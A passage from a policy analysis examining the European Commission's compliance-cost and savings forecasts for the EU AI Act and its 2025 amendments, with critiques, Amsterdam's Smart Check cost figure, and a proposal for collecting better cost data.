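Most of the forecasts come from the European Commission. When it proposed the AI Act, it put the maximum compliance cost for companies at 10,000 euros, Niestadt reports. Its staff later said that several of the original estimates could be too low. The Commission then forecast that its 2025 amendments would save up to 429.5 million euros a year in administrative costs:

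| Proposed change | Forecast saving per year |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending small firms' concessions to medium-sized companies | €2.5 million |

The total uses the highest estimate for the delay. With the lowest estimate, the three changes would save about 293 million euros. More than half of the higher total is unrelated to checking high-risk systems. That part is probably too high for the law the EU eventually passed, because the Parliament and Council kept a weaker duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, which they will still spend some money on. The saving from the delay is also temporary, since companies will have to pay for compliance once the rules begin.

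The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives an even larger figure, 5 billion euros by 2029. That figure covers a package of digital measures, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of checking AI.

The Commission was forecasting the benefits of its own proposal and did not carry out a separate impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and thinks other effects could outweigh the savings. In Shavell's terms, a forecast of administrative savings includes the money companies no longer spend on care but leaves out any increase in expected harm. If a company saves 10,000 euros by skipping an assessment and its software then wrongly stops ten families' payments, the forecast includes the 10,000 euros but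 not the families' losses.

Amsterdam spent roughly 535,000 euros on Smart Check, a rare cost figure from a real project. That total includes designing the model and running the pilot, so it does not show what the checks alone cost. The paperwork may not be the largest expense. For the housing office, continuing payments during investigations could cost far more than writing the assessment that recommended doing so.

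The Commission could soon get better figures, because it is already asking deployers to try out its draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. It could have them record the hours they spend, separate the new work from what the GDPR already requires, and note any faults they find and the cost of correcting them.
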